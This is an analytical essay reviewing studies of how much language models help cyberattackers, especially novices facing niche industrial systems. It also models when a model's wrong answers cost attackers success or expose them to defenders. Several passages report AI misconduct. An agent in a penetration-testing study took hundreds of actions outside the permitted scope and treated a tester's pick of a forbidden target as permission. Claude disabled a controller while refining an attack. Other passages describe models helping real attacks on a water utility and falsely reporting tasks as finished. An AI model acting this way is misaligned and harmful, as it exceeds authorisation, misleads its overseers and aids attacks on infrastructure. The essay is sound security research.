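An attacker may also need to adapt a known method to a slightly different product. Cybersecurity Dive reported in September 2026 on a laboratory test by the security company Forescout. Its researchers already had a working attack on one controller and used Claude to adapt it to a similar controller from the same manufacturer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could only crash the second controller, but Claude Opus 4.6 eventually took control of it. The work took eight hours, with a researcher steering the model away from false leads. The model then put the controller out of action while trying to improve the attack.

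The test conditions were nearly ideal, with a closely related device, a working original and an expert to guide the model. The test is good evidence that a model can help an expert with unfamiliar equipment. A novice would have had to provide the same guidance, and the test gives no reason to think they could.

### Has the gap narrowed?

None of these studies tested the strongest public models of December 2026. The exam results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. *CritBench* tested models up to GPT-5.1, and *PLCBench* tested models up to GPT-5.5.

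The gap between models' factual knowledge of general security and of product details has probably narrowed. Models were already close to full marks on general security, so any progress on product details would narrow the gap, and the AA-Omniscience results show that factual knowledge in general has improved quickly since late 2025. But newer models aren't always better on a given subject. In CyberCertBench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse on the industrial standard than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

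The evidence of progress is stronger for acting on equipment. GPT 5.5 reached the harmful goal at least once on every combination of controller and process. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a model complete its industrial test network for the first time, in 3 of 10 attempts. But this ability varies greatly between models. Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested alongside GPT 5.5 with the same tools, never got a working connection to either of the awkward controllers. In August 2026, an attacker using one of those two models still faced the problem with niche subjects that the NCSC had suggested in 2023.

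The progress is also clearest where the model can test its guesses on the device. A person who asks for advice gets something closer to the exam answers and the scripts that were never run, unless they report the results to the model and ask again.

### Working plants

The tests differ from a working plant in ways that mostly favour the attacker. In *PLCBench* the agent could already reach the controller, and the controller accepted its changes. The researchers had written the control programs themselves and had checked beforehand that each harmful goal was achievable. No operator was there to notice an overfull tank and intervene. The tank was simulated, so the study doesn't show whether anything would have broken. But a real attacker could take longer than an hour and help the model when it got stuck.

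A model can recognise an industrial system without enabling an attacker to affect it. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an attack in January 2026 on a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial systems. The attacker had Claude explore the utility's office network, and Claude correctly identified one server as a gateway to the industrial side and a valuable target. Attempts to log in to the server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

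The model took this attacker beyond their own knowledge of a specialised subject, and it was right. A login page stopped the attack, so the case is poor evidence for the NCSC's doubt. Dragos concluded that current models provide no new industrial capabilities but make industrial systems more visible to attackers already inside an office network.

In August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) jointly warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers at American sites. The agencies judged that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such scripts, according to Drives & Controls' *Cyberattackers are using AI to find vulnerable Siemens PLCs, US warns* (2026). The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University summarised the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development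 and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

Attackers can also disrupt a plant without much specialised knowledge, and in those cases it hardly matters how well a model knows the plant's controllers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that suspected Iran-linked hackers targeted water utilities in 12 US states in 2026, changing passwords and leaving operators temporarily unable to monitor their systems. Some utilities briefly suspended water service and others had sewage floods. The outlet doesn't connect these attacks with AI.

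## Can a novice tell a good answer from a bad one?

David C and Paul J expected models to help experts most, because experts can check the output. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar reason why models that do well on biology tests may do less for beginners. Novices may be unable to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to think of the right follow-up question.

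### What checking takes

Suppose a network administrator runs a command from a model to list the accounts on a server, and gets three names. The administrator knows that 200 people use the machine, and so can tell that the command missed most of them. A novice who has never seen such a list doesn't know how long it should be, and will probably accept the three names.

The administrator can also help the model by describing what was odd about the result, whereas a novice may only be able to report that the command didn't work. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, observed 41 people using models in a live security competition. One participant with no experience said afterwards that their greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask.

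A quick, visible failure makes up for some of this missing knowledge. If a command returns an error within a second, a beginner can see that it failed and paste the message back to the model. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because there may be nothing to find or the search may have been wrong.

Delayed feedback makes it harder to work out which step went wrong. Suppose a task has five steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. All five will be right in about 33 per cent of attempts (0.8⁵). A user who can see at once whether each step worked knows which one to redo, but if the result shows only after the last step, about two attempts in three will fail and any of the five steps could be the cause.

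Some wrong answers look correct even after testing. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) describe the "fake fix", a repair to a program that passes every test the programmer can see but leaves the security flaw in place. They plan to count fake fixes with hidden tests in a trial of 60 developers. In a pilot, eight PhD students produced two fake fixes without a model's help and none with it, too few to show whether using a model makes fake fixes more or less common.

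*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) includes a newer competitor's account and recommends treating a model's answer as a hypothesis to check. Checking is easy in a competition, because each challenge hides a secret piece of text and finding it proves success. An attacker searching an unfamiliar company's network for valuable data has no such confirmation.

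### What experienced testers catch

Penetration testers attack an organisation's systems with its permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do, so they ought to be good at checking a model's advice. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with a median of three years' experience in this work. Of the 159 who had used a model for it in the past year, about 75 per cent said they verified its output substantially before building on it. Asked for up to two of their most frequent problems, 27 per cent named wrong technical judgements and 37 per cent named misreadings of the target or the best direction of attack.

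People don't always check as much as they intend to. Before the competition, most of Tang and colleagues' participants said they preferred to understand a suggested command fully before running it. But participants, including those with a lot of expertise, usually ran commands at once. The median time between the model's suggestion and the participant's message reporting the result was 23 seconds, and participants rejected fewer than 1 per cent of suggested commands. Running a command is a way of checking it, but only if a failure would be visible.

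In the second part of their study, Yu and colleagues watched testers at work. They matched 40 people in pairs by experience and randomly assigned one member of each pair to work with an agent. Each person had eight hours to test a copy of the same network.

| Measure | With the agent (20 people) | Without it (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid findings, average per person | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Score weighted by severity, average | 65.95 | 26.75 |
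| Systems with at least one finding, average | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| People with a finding in the internal network | 13 | 3 |
| People who tested outside the permitted scope | 15 | 2 |
| Actions outside the permitted scope, total | 505 | 8 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent made more findings and scored higher. But the highest score, 158, came from a tester without an agent, and the unaided group made 16 findings that nobody with an agent made.

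Yu and colleagues also sorted the 1,131 times testers intervened in the agent's work. Testers told the agent what to do next in 544 of these interventions (nearly half), limited or stopped it in 243, and asked it for information or verification in 146. They pointed out an error in only 40, or 3.5 per cent. The study didn't count the errors testers could have caught, so the share they missed is unknown.

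Some of the errors that testers caught had left a visible sign. One tester couldn't reproduce a result that the agent had reported, so the agent corrected its method and its report. Another knew from experience that a step was taking too long and asked why, which led the agent to find the fault. A novice could have noticed that the result didn't reproduce, but probably not that the step was slow. The agent also caught a mistake by a tester, who had misread some information about the network.

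Errors in the written reports were easier to miss. One tester submitted a report that attributed stolen login details to the wrong machine. In another case, the agent described a suspected flaw as an account takeover, though no account had been taken over. Experts rejected 25.5 per cent of the 411 findings that assisted testers submitted. They also rejected about 19 per cent of the 139 from unaided testers, a figure calculated from the study's averages. The agent therefore raised the share of rejected findings only modestly, but their number rose from about 27 to 105. Not all of these were false, since the experts also rejected claims that merely extended another finding.

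A model's conclusion that nothing is left to try is especially hard to check. One tester accepted this conclusion and stopped, while another asked the agent to keep looking, and the agent then reached the internal network.

When Yu and colleagues ran the same agent alone, it made 22 findings, more than the average assisted tester, but none in the internal network. It kept working on an application that, in the main study, a tester had told it to leave for a more promising one. This was a single run, but together with the small number of corrections, it suggests that the testers' expertise mattered more for choosing a direction than for catching false statements.

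The testers had only loose control over the agent. Four of them accounted for 87 per cent of the 505 actions outside the permitted scope, but even when Yu and colleagues excluded those four, out-of-scope actions were much more common with the agent than without it. In one case the agent proposed a forbidden target, the tester selected it, and the agent treated the choice as permission. Criminals have no permitted scope, but they may have just as little control over an agent.

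None of these testers was a novice. Even the least experienced pair had worked on practical projects, and 13 of the 20 pairs had sustained or extensive experience. They knew enough to check a model's answers but still missed errors, and they gained a great deal from using the model despite those errors.

### Do experts gain more?

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) found that novices gained more from using a model than the other participants did. The 48 participants, half of them self-described novices, did reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. Each person analysed two programs of similar difficulty, one with a model and one without. Two researchers marked the written explanations out of 8, and the study calculated a rate of understanding by dividing each mark by the minutes taken.

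Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without a model and 0.07 with one. Basque and colleagues report this as a rise of about 98 per cent, presumably calculated from unrounded figures. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would make the improvement much smaller. Experts' rate barely changed, and novices with a model did not differ significantly from experts. The novices had two years' experience on average, so they are closer to the NCSC's stuck attacker than to a complete beginner.

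Experts can be better at using a model and still gain less from it, because they could already do more without it. In an invented example, a novice alone answers 10 of 100 questions correctly, an expert alone answers 70, and a model answers 60. A novice who accepts everything the model says gets 60 right, a gain of 50. An expert who uses the model selectively might get 85 right, a gain of 15. On a niche topic where the model answers only 15 correctly, the novice's gain shrinks to 5.

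Novices also differed greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. They made up five of the ten people who understood the most per minute with a model, and nine of the ten who understood the least.

Basque and colleagues found some of the worst errors where participants had no way to test the answer, because they could read the programs but not run them. Three people reported a nonexistent security flaw that the model had suggested, and spent more than three times as long as average on that code. But misunderstandings were just as common without a model, appearing in ten of the 48 explanations written with one and ten of the 48 written without. The models were old, mostly from 2024.

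In the security competition, some beginners used the models much better than others. Among participants who knew little about security but had more experience of solving security problems with AI, 64 per cent achieved middling to high scores. Among those with neither kind of experience, 85 per cent solved at most one challenge. These groups were small. Tang and colleagues measured experience with AI by counting the security challenges a person had solved with it, so the measure may also reflect security skill.

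The weakest teams often gave the model the whole challenge repeatedly without adding anything, which Tang and colleagues call "answer shopping". Answer shopping succeeded 13 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for novices' requests in general. The participant who hadn't known what to ask kept asking for explanations instead, used what they learned in their next requests, and finished second among those with no experience.

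Models have helped non-expert defenders too. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), 58 non-experts were better at recognising phishing emails or intrusions when they had a model's help. They relied on the model more when the task was complex, which is when they were probably least able to check its answers.

### Trusting wrong answers and ignoring right ones

People may over-rely on a model, meaning they accept its wrong answers, even when they have doubts. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted false information in a model's answers. The people who relied on it most sometimes hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still adopted the false information. Asking the same model again is a weak check because its reply may repeat the mistake.

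Independent evidence helps people check an AI's answer more than a model's explanation does. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked participants to judge whether AI-generated answers were accurate. They worked faster with relevant passages from the source document than with the whole document, and did about as well. Explanations written by a model also made them faster, but led them to trust the AI too much and judge less accurately. On a niche topic, there may be no source passage to consult.

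*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that general-purpose models can create an "illusion of universal competence". A novice who has had 20 good answers on common subjects may not realise that the next question is about a niche one, where the model is less reliable.

People can also reject or overlook a correct answer, which is called under-reliance. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes a randomised study by Goh and colleagues (2024) that gave complex case histories to doctors and to ChatGPT, and suggests that the doctors may have resisted the model's reasoning even when it was correct. Expertise can therefore make people too sceptical as well as better at checking answers.

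Under-reliance may also explain part of a result in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. All the tasks were done on a computer, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours. Novices using models had an adjusted accuracy of just over 17 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for those using only the internet. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, not of these percentages. Four of the tests had results from experts, and novices with models beat experts without them on three.

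Yet the models alone did better on many of the tests than the novices who used them. On one test, the models scored 49 per cent and the novices scored 25 per cent. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where some participants had found questions online.

Novices therefore failed to get correct answers that the models could have given them. They may have asked the wrong questions, or received the right answer and not used it. About 83 per cent of the participants with models tried to verify what the models told them, but those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they said they were 100 per cent certain, those with models scored about 45 per cent on average, and those without models scored 35 per cent.

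A novice who checks answers without enough knowledge can make the results worse. In the invented example, the model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the novice alone answers 10. If the novice rejects 30 of the model's answers at random and answers those questions alone, they get 42 + 3 = 45 right instead of 60. But this calculation treats all errors as equally serious. An attacker who could lose everything through one wrong answer might have good reason to reject more answers.

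Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals do. A user recognises a refusal at once and can look elsewhere, but may follow a wrong answer into a dead end while growing more confident.

### From biology to computer attacks

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques worked without guidance for eight weeks. All of them had the internet, and 77 also had language models. Of those 77, 4 completed the core set of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without models (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

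That result is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis that combined all the tasks, people with models were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

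The novices using models slowly noticed their limits. Between the second and eighth weeks, their belief that the models were helping declined, while people without models became more convinced that one would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. A video can show what a correct result looks like, which a novice needs to know to check their own work.

The difficulties of biology only partly apply to computer attacks. Laboratory work requires manual skill, and a mistake may not show for days. A computer often responds within seconds, and a person can copy a command exactly and try it again with little effort. Most of Zhang and colleagues' tests were questions, which give no sign that an answer is wrong. Both studies may therefore understate how much a model helps on tasks where failures show quickly.

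Unlike a laboratory experiment, a computer network has defenders who can change it while an attacker is inside. A correct answer can then stop working, and the attacker can't tell whether the model was wrong. Some of what an attacker needs to know is also specific to one organisation, whereas cells and chemicals behave much the same in any laboratory.

The effect sizes from biology therefore shouldn't be applied to computer attacks, especially as both studies mostly used models from mid-2025. The mistakes novices make probably carry over better, since poor questions and misplaced trust also appeared in the security competition. The RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues, with 157 participants, tests computer attacks directly. Agents that check their own work also leave less for the user to check.

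## When does a wrong answer cost the attacker little?

A novice's inability to recognise a wrong answer may not matter if they lose almost nothing by acting on it. Two papers from 2025 argue that attackers can often tolerate a model's mistakes. One compares the mistakes to the guesses that security testers make every day, and the other treats them as small losses spread over many victims.

### Wrong answers as guesses

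In *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, Happe and Cito (2025) try to explain why such unreliable models do well at breaking into systems. They call their explanation partly speculative, and it draws on the 13 years one of them has spent as a professional tester. They argue that much of a tester's work is recognising patterns. More than 90 per cent of the Global Fortune 1000 companies manage their users' accounts with the same Microsoft product, so testers keep meeting the same weaknesses. Testers also seldom know exactly what they are dealing with, so they guess at a weakness, try it, and move on if nothing happens.

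Hallucinations fit into this routine fairly well. Happe and Cito think they can even help "in small amounts", because an invented weakness is in effect a hypothesis to test.

For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed 12 professional security testers, and the interviews show that much of the job is guesswork. When a website returned an error, for example, a tester might not know whether they had found a flaw, been blocked by a filter, or caused an ordinary fault. A model that misreads such an error is making a mistake that a professional could also make.

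But testers know when they are guessing, whereas a novice who believes a hallucination may blame something else when the attempt fails. The comparison therefore suits people who already treat the model's answers as hypotheses. It also suits common systems better than niche ones, because common systems more often fit the patterns behind the guesses. Happe and Cito don't say how many hallucinations count as a small amount, and a model may produce more than that on a niche topic.

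Testers can also guess wrong with little consequence because their clients allow it. According to the interviews, secrecy is optional in ordinary penetration tests and never part of tests on industrial equipment. Only "red-team" exercises, which also test how the defenders respond, must always be covert. Clients commonly switch off firewalls or limits on the number of requests to speed up the work, and some provide a separate copy of the system for destructive tests. Criminals don't get this help. Happe and Cito (2025) acknowledge part of the problem, noting that a failed attack can lock accounts or crash a server, and that running a model repeatedly during a covert test might trigger detection.

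In one of their examples, wrong answers had only minor consequences for the person using the model. The security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model part of the source code of the Linux operating system and ran the same request 100 times. Eight runs correctly identified a previously unknown flaw. The other 92 used computing time, and someone had to sort the good reports from the bad, but no defender could notice the failures because the model was only reading code.

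*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between targets that an attacker can reset and targets on which earlier attempts have lasting effects. A program on the attacker's own computer is the same at every attempt, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. The paper allows repeated attempts on the first kind of target and only one on the second. A limit of one is probably too strict for many real networks, where an attacker can often try something else, though perhaps from a worse position. The NCSC's attacker, stuck inside somebody else's network, faces the second kind of target.

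### Spreading the losses over many victims

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, consider criminals who want money and don't much care whose it is. They measure the value of an attack with a simple formula, adapted from a 2017 study of ransomware:

*value = profit per exploit × number affected − cost*

The attacker's costs come from finding a flaw and developing an exploit, which is a working method of attacking it. Carlini and colleagues argue that if 1 or 10 per cent of attempts fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attack loses only 1 or 10 per cent of its potential value.

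Suppose an exploit brings in 100 dollars per victim, affects 1,000 victims and costs 20,000 dollars to develop. Its net value is 100 × 1,000 − 20,000 = 80,000 dollars. If 10 per cent of the attempts fail, the net value is 100 × 900 − 20,000 = 70,000 dollars. Revenue falls by 10 per cent, but net value falls by 12.5 per cent, because the attacker pays the full development cost either way.

The difference is small here but grows as the profit margin shrinks. If development cost 90,000 dollars, the same 10 per cent failure rate would eliminate the profit. But a model may also reduce the cost. If it cut development costs from 20,000 to 5,000 dollars, the attacker would make 85,000 dollars even with 10 per cent of attempts failing, which is more than the more expensive, reliable method earned. The cheaper method would do worse only if more than 15 per cent of attempts failed.

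*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical model of attackers and defenders, gives a similar result for a single attack. An attack that costs *c* and brings in *b* if it succeeds is worth trying as long as the chance of the defender blocking it is below 1 − *c*/*b*. If the benefit is 100, that limit is 80 per cent for an attack that costs 20 and 95 per cent for one that costs 5. A cheap language model can therefore let an attacker tolerate more failures by lowering the cost of each attempt, even if the model is no more accurate.

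Criminals who attack in volume probably fail most of the time already. In one part of their risk model, Murray and colleagues assume that about 10 per cent of a ransomware group's attacks succeed technically, and that 30 per cent of those victims pay. A group that wanted one payment a month would need 400 attacks a year. If a model's errors reduced technical success from 10 to 9 per cent, the group would need about 444. Murray and colleagues point out that there is little data on failed attempts, but on these figures, the 44 extra attacks a year seem unlikely to deter the group.

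Carlini and colleagues also tested part of their argument by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 little-used browser extensions for security flaws. It flagged 54, and the researchers confirmed a flaw in 19 of those, or 35 per cent. The other 65 per cent were false reports, far above the 10 per cent error rate in the argument, but the model still found 19 flaws for 270 dollars in fees. As with the Linux code, the false reports alerted nobody. However, experts spent time checking each one by hand, which a novice couldn't have done. Carlini and colleagues expected later models to do the checking themselves.

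That argument is about a "capable cybercrime group", technically sophisticated and moderately well funded, rather than novices. Such a group can presumably tell when an attack has worked and collect the money. The attacker the NCSC describes may have neither that skill nor a thousand other victims to try if one attack fails.

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. An attacker who is stuck in one company's network is in the targeted position. A 10 per cent chance of failure reduces expected takings by 10 per cent in both cases, but an attacker with 1,000 victims can count on losing about 100 of them, while an attacker with one victim gets everything or nothing.

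### When one failure spoils the others

The formula assumes that a failed attempt does not affect the others. Carlini and colleagues themselves mention an exception. If a criminal uses an infected computer to send fraudulent messages to its owner's contacts, one suspicious recipient may warn the owner, which can endanger the whole operation.

Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, built a model around this possibility long before language models. Their thief uses one unreported flaw to rob victim after victim, until defenders discover the method and fix the flaw. If there are always more victims of the same kind, the total value of the method is

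*expected profit per theft / chance that a theft exposes the method*

If each theft brings an expected profit of 100 dollars and a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the method is worth 2,000 dollars. If a model's mistakes make 10 per cent of the thefts fail without affecting exposure, the value falls to 1,800 dollars, leaving aside the risk of punishment. If the mistakes instead double the chance of exposure to 10 per cent, it falls to 1,000 dollars.

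The same number of wrong answers can cost the thief a tenth of the takings or half of them, depending on what each one does. Carlini and colleagues' percentages cover only plain failures. Schechter and Smith's result also depends on defenders fixing the flaw once they know about it. If they are slow to fix it, the thief loses less from exposure.

Schechter and Smith also considered thieves who automate an attack on many victims at once. The program has to make the same assumptions about every victim, and a wrong one may cause the attack to fail or raise the chance of the thief being discovered and convicted. In their model, failure at a single target can lose the loot from every target. A language model could avoid some of these shared mistakes by adapting the attack to each victim. But it may also repeat its own mistakes, as models do when they invent the same package names again and again,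 and if it is wrong about a product, the attack could fail against everyone who uses that product.

### Trying until something works

An attacker with only one target may still get several attempts, and needs just one to succeed before the defender steps in. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the defender notices and stops the attacker with probability *q*. Otherwise the attacker tries again from the same position. The chance that success comes first is

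*p / (p + (1 − p)q)*

The denominator is the chance that an attempt either succeeds or gets the attacker stopped. The numerator is the chance that it succeeds. The fraction leaves out failures that nobody notices, because they only lead to another attempt.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (*p*) | Failures never noticed (*q* = 0) | 5% of failures noticed and stopped (*q* = 0.05) | 50% of failures noticed and stopped (*q* = 0.5) |
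|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 83% | 33% |
| 2% | 100% | 29% | 4% |

If nobody notices the failures, even a very unreliable model succeeds eventually. At *p* = 0.02 it takes 50 attempts on average, so the attacker needs only patience and computing time. Heelan was in roughly this position with the Linux code.

If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of being stopped after each failure, they still succeed 83 per cent of the time with a model that is wrong four times out of five. Judging the model by its error rate alone would badly underestimate it. But if a niche topic reduces *p* to 2 per cent and the defender catches half of all failures, the attacker succeeds in only 4 per cent of cases. Here the NCSC's doubt looks well founded, though the model may still provide some uplift. If a search engine gave the same attacker a *p* of 1 per cent, they would succeed about 2 per cent of the time,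 half as often as with the model.

When success is rare, the odds of succeeding before being stopped are close to *p*/*q*, where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *q* is the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker stopped. Halving the model's reliability, and so *p*, then hurts the attacker about as much as doubling *q*. Estimating the attacker's odds therefore requires both numbers.

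The formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from failures will do better, and one who keeps acting on the same hallucination will do worse. The formula also assumes that the attacker never gives up or runs out of money, which overstates the attacker's chances. It assumes that a defender notices only failures, although a successful step can also set off an alarm. Finally, it assumes that an attacker whom the defender has stopped never returns, although some do.

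### Four hundred attacks on one decoy

Trying again is useful only if the next attempt can turn out differently. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) measured how much identical attempts vary. He had four models each attack the same honeypot, a decoy system for observing attacks, 100 times. The honeypot had three deliberately weak services. The models worked as agents, taking one step per round for up to 25 rounds.

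| Model | All three services broken into (runs) | Two (runs) | One (runs) | None (runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 2 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 38 | 6 | 0 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 36 | 18 | 21 |

The result for Claude is misleading because an outage at Anthropic cut short 39 of its runs. The other 61 all succeeded completely. Erdem first mistook the interruptions for refusals, but corrected this after checking the logs. Claude was probably the most consistent of the four on this target.

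The other models' results varied for different reasons. Qwen, a small open-weight model, wrongly reported that it had finished in 52 runs and stopped within three rounds in another 20. GPT-4o-mini ran out of rounds in 23 runs and stopped too early in 21. Gemini stopped early in eight runs, after a first scan wrongly suggested that the target was switched off. These are wrong answers too, since the model drew a false conclusion about the state of the attack, but they ended the attack instead of exposing anyone. A person watching could have started another run.

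Another run would often have helped. If Qwen's runs are independent and each has a 25 per cent chance of complete success, at least one of three runs will succeed completely 58 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten 94 per cent of the time. Erdem found no sign that Qwen's success rate changed over its 100 runs, which fits the assumption of a constant chance. The same was true of every other model except Claude, whose success rate fell as the outage got worse.

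Models could reach the same result in different ways. Erdem counted 98 different sequences of attack stages in GPT-4o-mini's 100 runs, 69 in Qwen's and 48 in Gemini's. Claude had 28, but its number isn't comparable because it ran with a setting that makes output more random. A model that varies its approach is less likely to repeat the same mistake, but Gemini varied less than GPT-4o-mini and fully succeeded more often.

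*Agentic Security* (2026) explains that runs with the same setup diverge because a model normally picks its words partly at random. Two runs stay identical only if every decision comes out the same way. If a run has 50 decisions and each has at most a 95 per cent chance of coming out the same again, the chance of two identical runs is at most 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. The paper also reports that two customers of an automated testing system got different numbers of findings when they scanned the same unchanged code twice.

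The software around the model also matters. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025), researchers ran each task three times. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, failed to solve about a quarter of the tasks on all three attempts, while a system that left more of the planning to conventional software solved every task every time.

Erdem's success rates are little evidence of how models would do on niche topics or guarded networks. One of the three services was a well-known training application, the weaknesses were simple, and the instructions listed the stages to work through. The software also nudged models that got stuck. None of the four models tested is among the strongest of December 2026. The study describes no defender who responded to the attacks, so it measures something like *p* on an easy target, with *q* at zero.

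Even if a defender had been present, they might have had little time to act. In runs where a model broke into anything, the first success came within about 15 to 30 seconds, though Erdem warns against expecting the same speed elsewhere. An attacker who fails on a live network can't count on a fresh start like the ones Erdem's models had. The next attempt may begin with a locked account, a crashed server or an administrator already investigating the first.

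## When does a wrong answer give the attacker away?

The target or the model's provider may notice the attacker. The target sees only what the attacker does with an answer, while the provider has the questions the attacker asked.

### What the target can see

Most business computers keep logs, which are records of events such as logins, programs starting and refused requests. An attacker who follows a good answer adds some entries, and one who follows a bad answer usually adds more, because the log also records the failed attempt, the variations the attacker tried next, and perhaps a crash that brings an administrator to the machine.

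The entries may also look out of place. Without details of the network, a model may suggest contacting a server that doesn't exist there or using a feature the company never installed. Staff have little reason to do either. Following a correct answer can look just as odd, for example if the attacker uses a receptionist's account to request a list of every computer in the company.

A single failure seldom gives an attacker away, because employees mistype passwords and open the wrong folders all day. A combination of oddities is stronger evidence. Suppose a company has 5,000 accounts, and on a normal day one in 1,000 asks for an unusually long list of users. An alarm for that alone would go off five times a day with no attacker present. If one account in 100 also tries to reach a server that doesn't exist on a normal day, and the two oddities are independent, an alarm that requires both would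 go off falsely about once every 20 days, which even a small team can investigate. Each wrong answer the attacker acts on may add another oddity to the combination.

A log entry doesn't stop anyone by itself. Suppose a company records 90 per cent of failed actions, its software or staff pick out 30 per cent of those, and somebody responds in time to half of the ones picked out. Then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135, so about one failed action in seven stops the attack. (This is the *q* of the calculation about repeated attempts.)

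### Broken malware and blank emails

Selena Larson, principal threat researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, thinks AI has made many attacks weaker. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports a talk she gave in Dublin on 11 November 2026. She called the claim that AI automatically makes attackers better at hacking "marketing nonsense", but accepted that it has made their campaigns faster and larger.

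Proofpoint often finds AI-generated malware that doesn't work, or whose comments don't match what the code does. Much of it simply fails, which helps the defender only if the broken program leaves traces that someone notices.

In her phishing example, the errors come closer to exposing the attacker. A group that Proofpoint tracks as TA4903 impersonates US government bodies to defraud companies. Its messages used to be sophisticated, but since it began using AI, the text of its emails often hasn't matched the subject line or the attachment, and some emails have had no text at all. The fake websites it builds with AI coding tools also look so alike that targets can spot them more easily.

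This is better evidence than a collection of bad emails, because Larson is comparing one group's work before and after it adopted AI. But other things may have changed too, such as the group's members. If TA4903 now sends far more messages, it could also be making more money even though the messages are worse. The mistakes have little to do with specialised subjects. A model can write a convincing email on almost any subject, and anybody can see that a message is blank, so it seems that nobody checked the messages before sending them.

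Larson also suggested that perfect spelling can make a message less believable, since real people make mistakes. That is a reasonable guess, but Coker reports no measurements to support it.

An exploit from August 2026, which combined three flaws in a web browser, best fits the NCSC's warning. The attackers had language models do the specialised work of writing it from the notes that accompany software updates. It often didn't behave as intended, and it generated so much conspicuous activity, or "noise", that defenders could easily identify the attempts. Even so, several state-aligned groups adopted it rapidly, according to the title of the Proofpoint analysis that Coker links to. They may have thought it worked well enough.

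Larson gave examples, but Coker's article has no figures for how many AI-assisted attacks went wrong in these ways. Proofpoint's *2026* (2026), a December post about "AI slop", likewise describes the reality as "much sloppier" than the warnings and hype.

### A script with a placeholder left in

Huntress, which monitors companies' networks for intruders, describes a mistake in more detail in *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*. In June 2026, it investigated an attack in which the attacker logged in to a company's server with stolen credentials and, within minutes, ran a script to list the network's users and computers.

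Huntress is sure that a model wrote the script. The script's title includes "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker pasted error messages back into a chatbot until the code ran. The script tries five ways of finding the server that manages the company's accounts. The fifth contains a made-up server name, which the model had put in as an example and the attacker never replaced.

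This error probably didn't hinder the attacker, because the script would use the made-up name only if the other four methods had failed. According to UltraViolet Cyber's *Threat Advisory*, neither the placeholder nor the other leftovers affected the script's core function, and the attacker went on to take data. The program for copying files out arrived about half an hour after the script.

The placeholder didn't reveal the attack to Huntress either. Its analysts rebuilt the whole script from the server's logs, which would have recorded a flawless script just as well. The placeholder did reveal that a model had written the code. An answer can evidently also be conspicuous because it is too thorough. Huntress calls the script "noisy" mainly because it collected so much so aggressively, and even produced a formatted report on the results, which the analysts suspect came from the model rather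 than the attacker.

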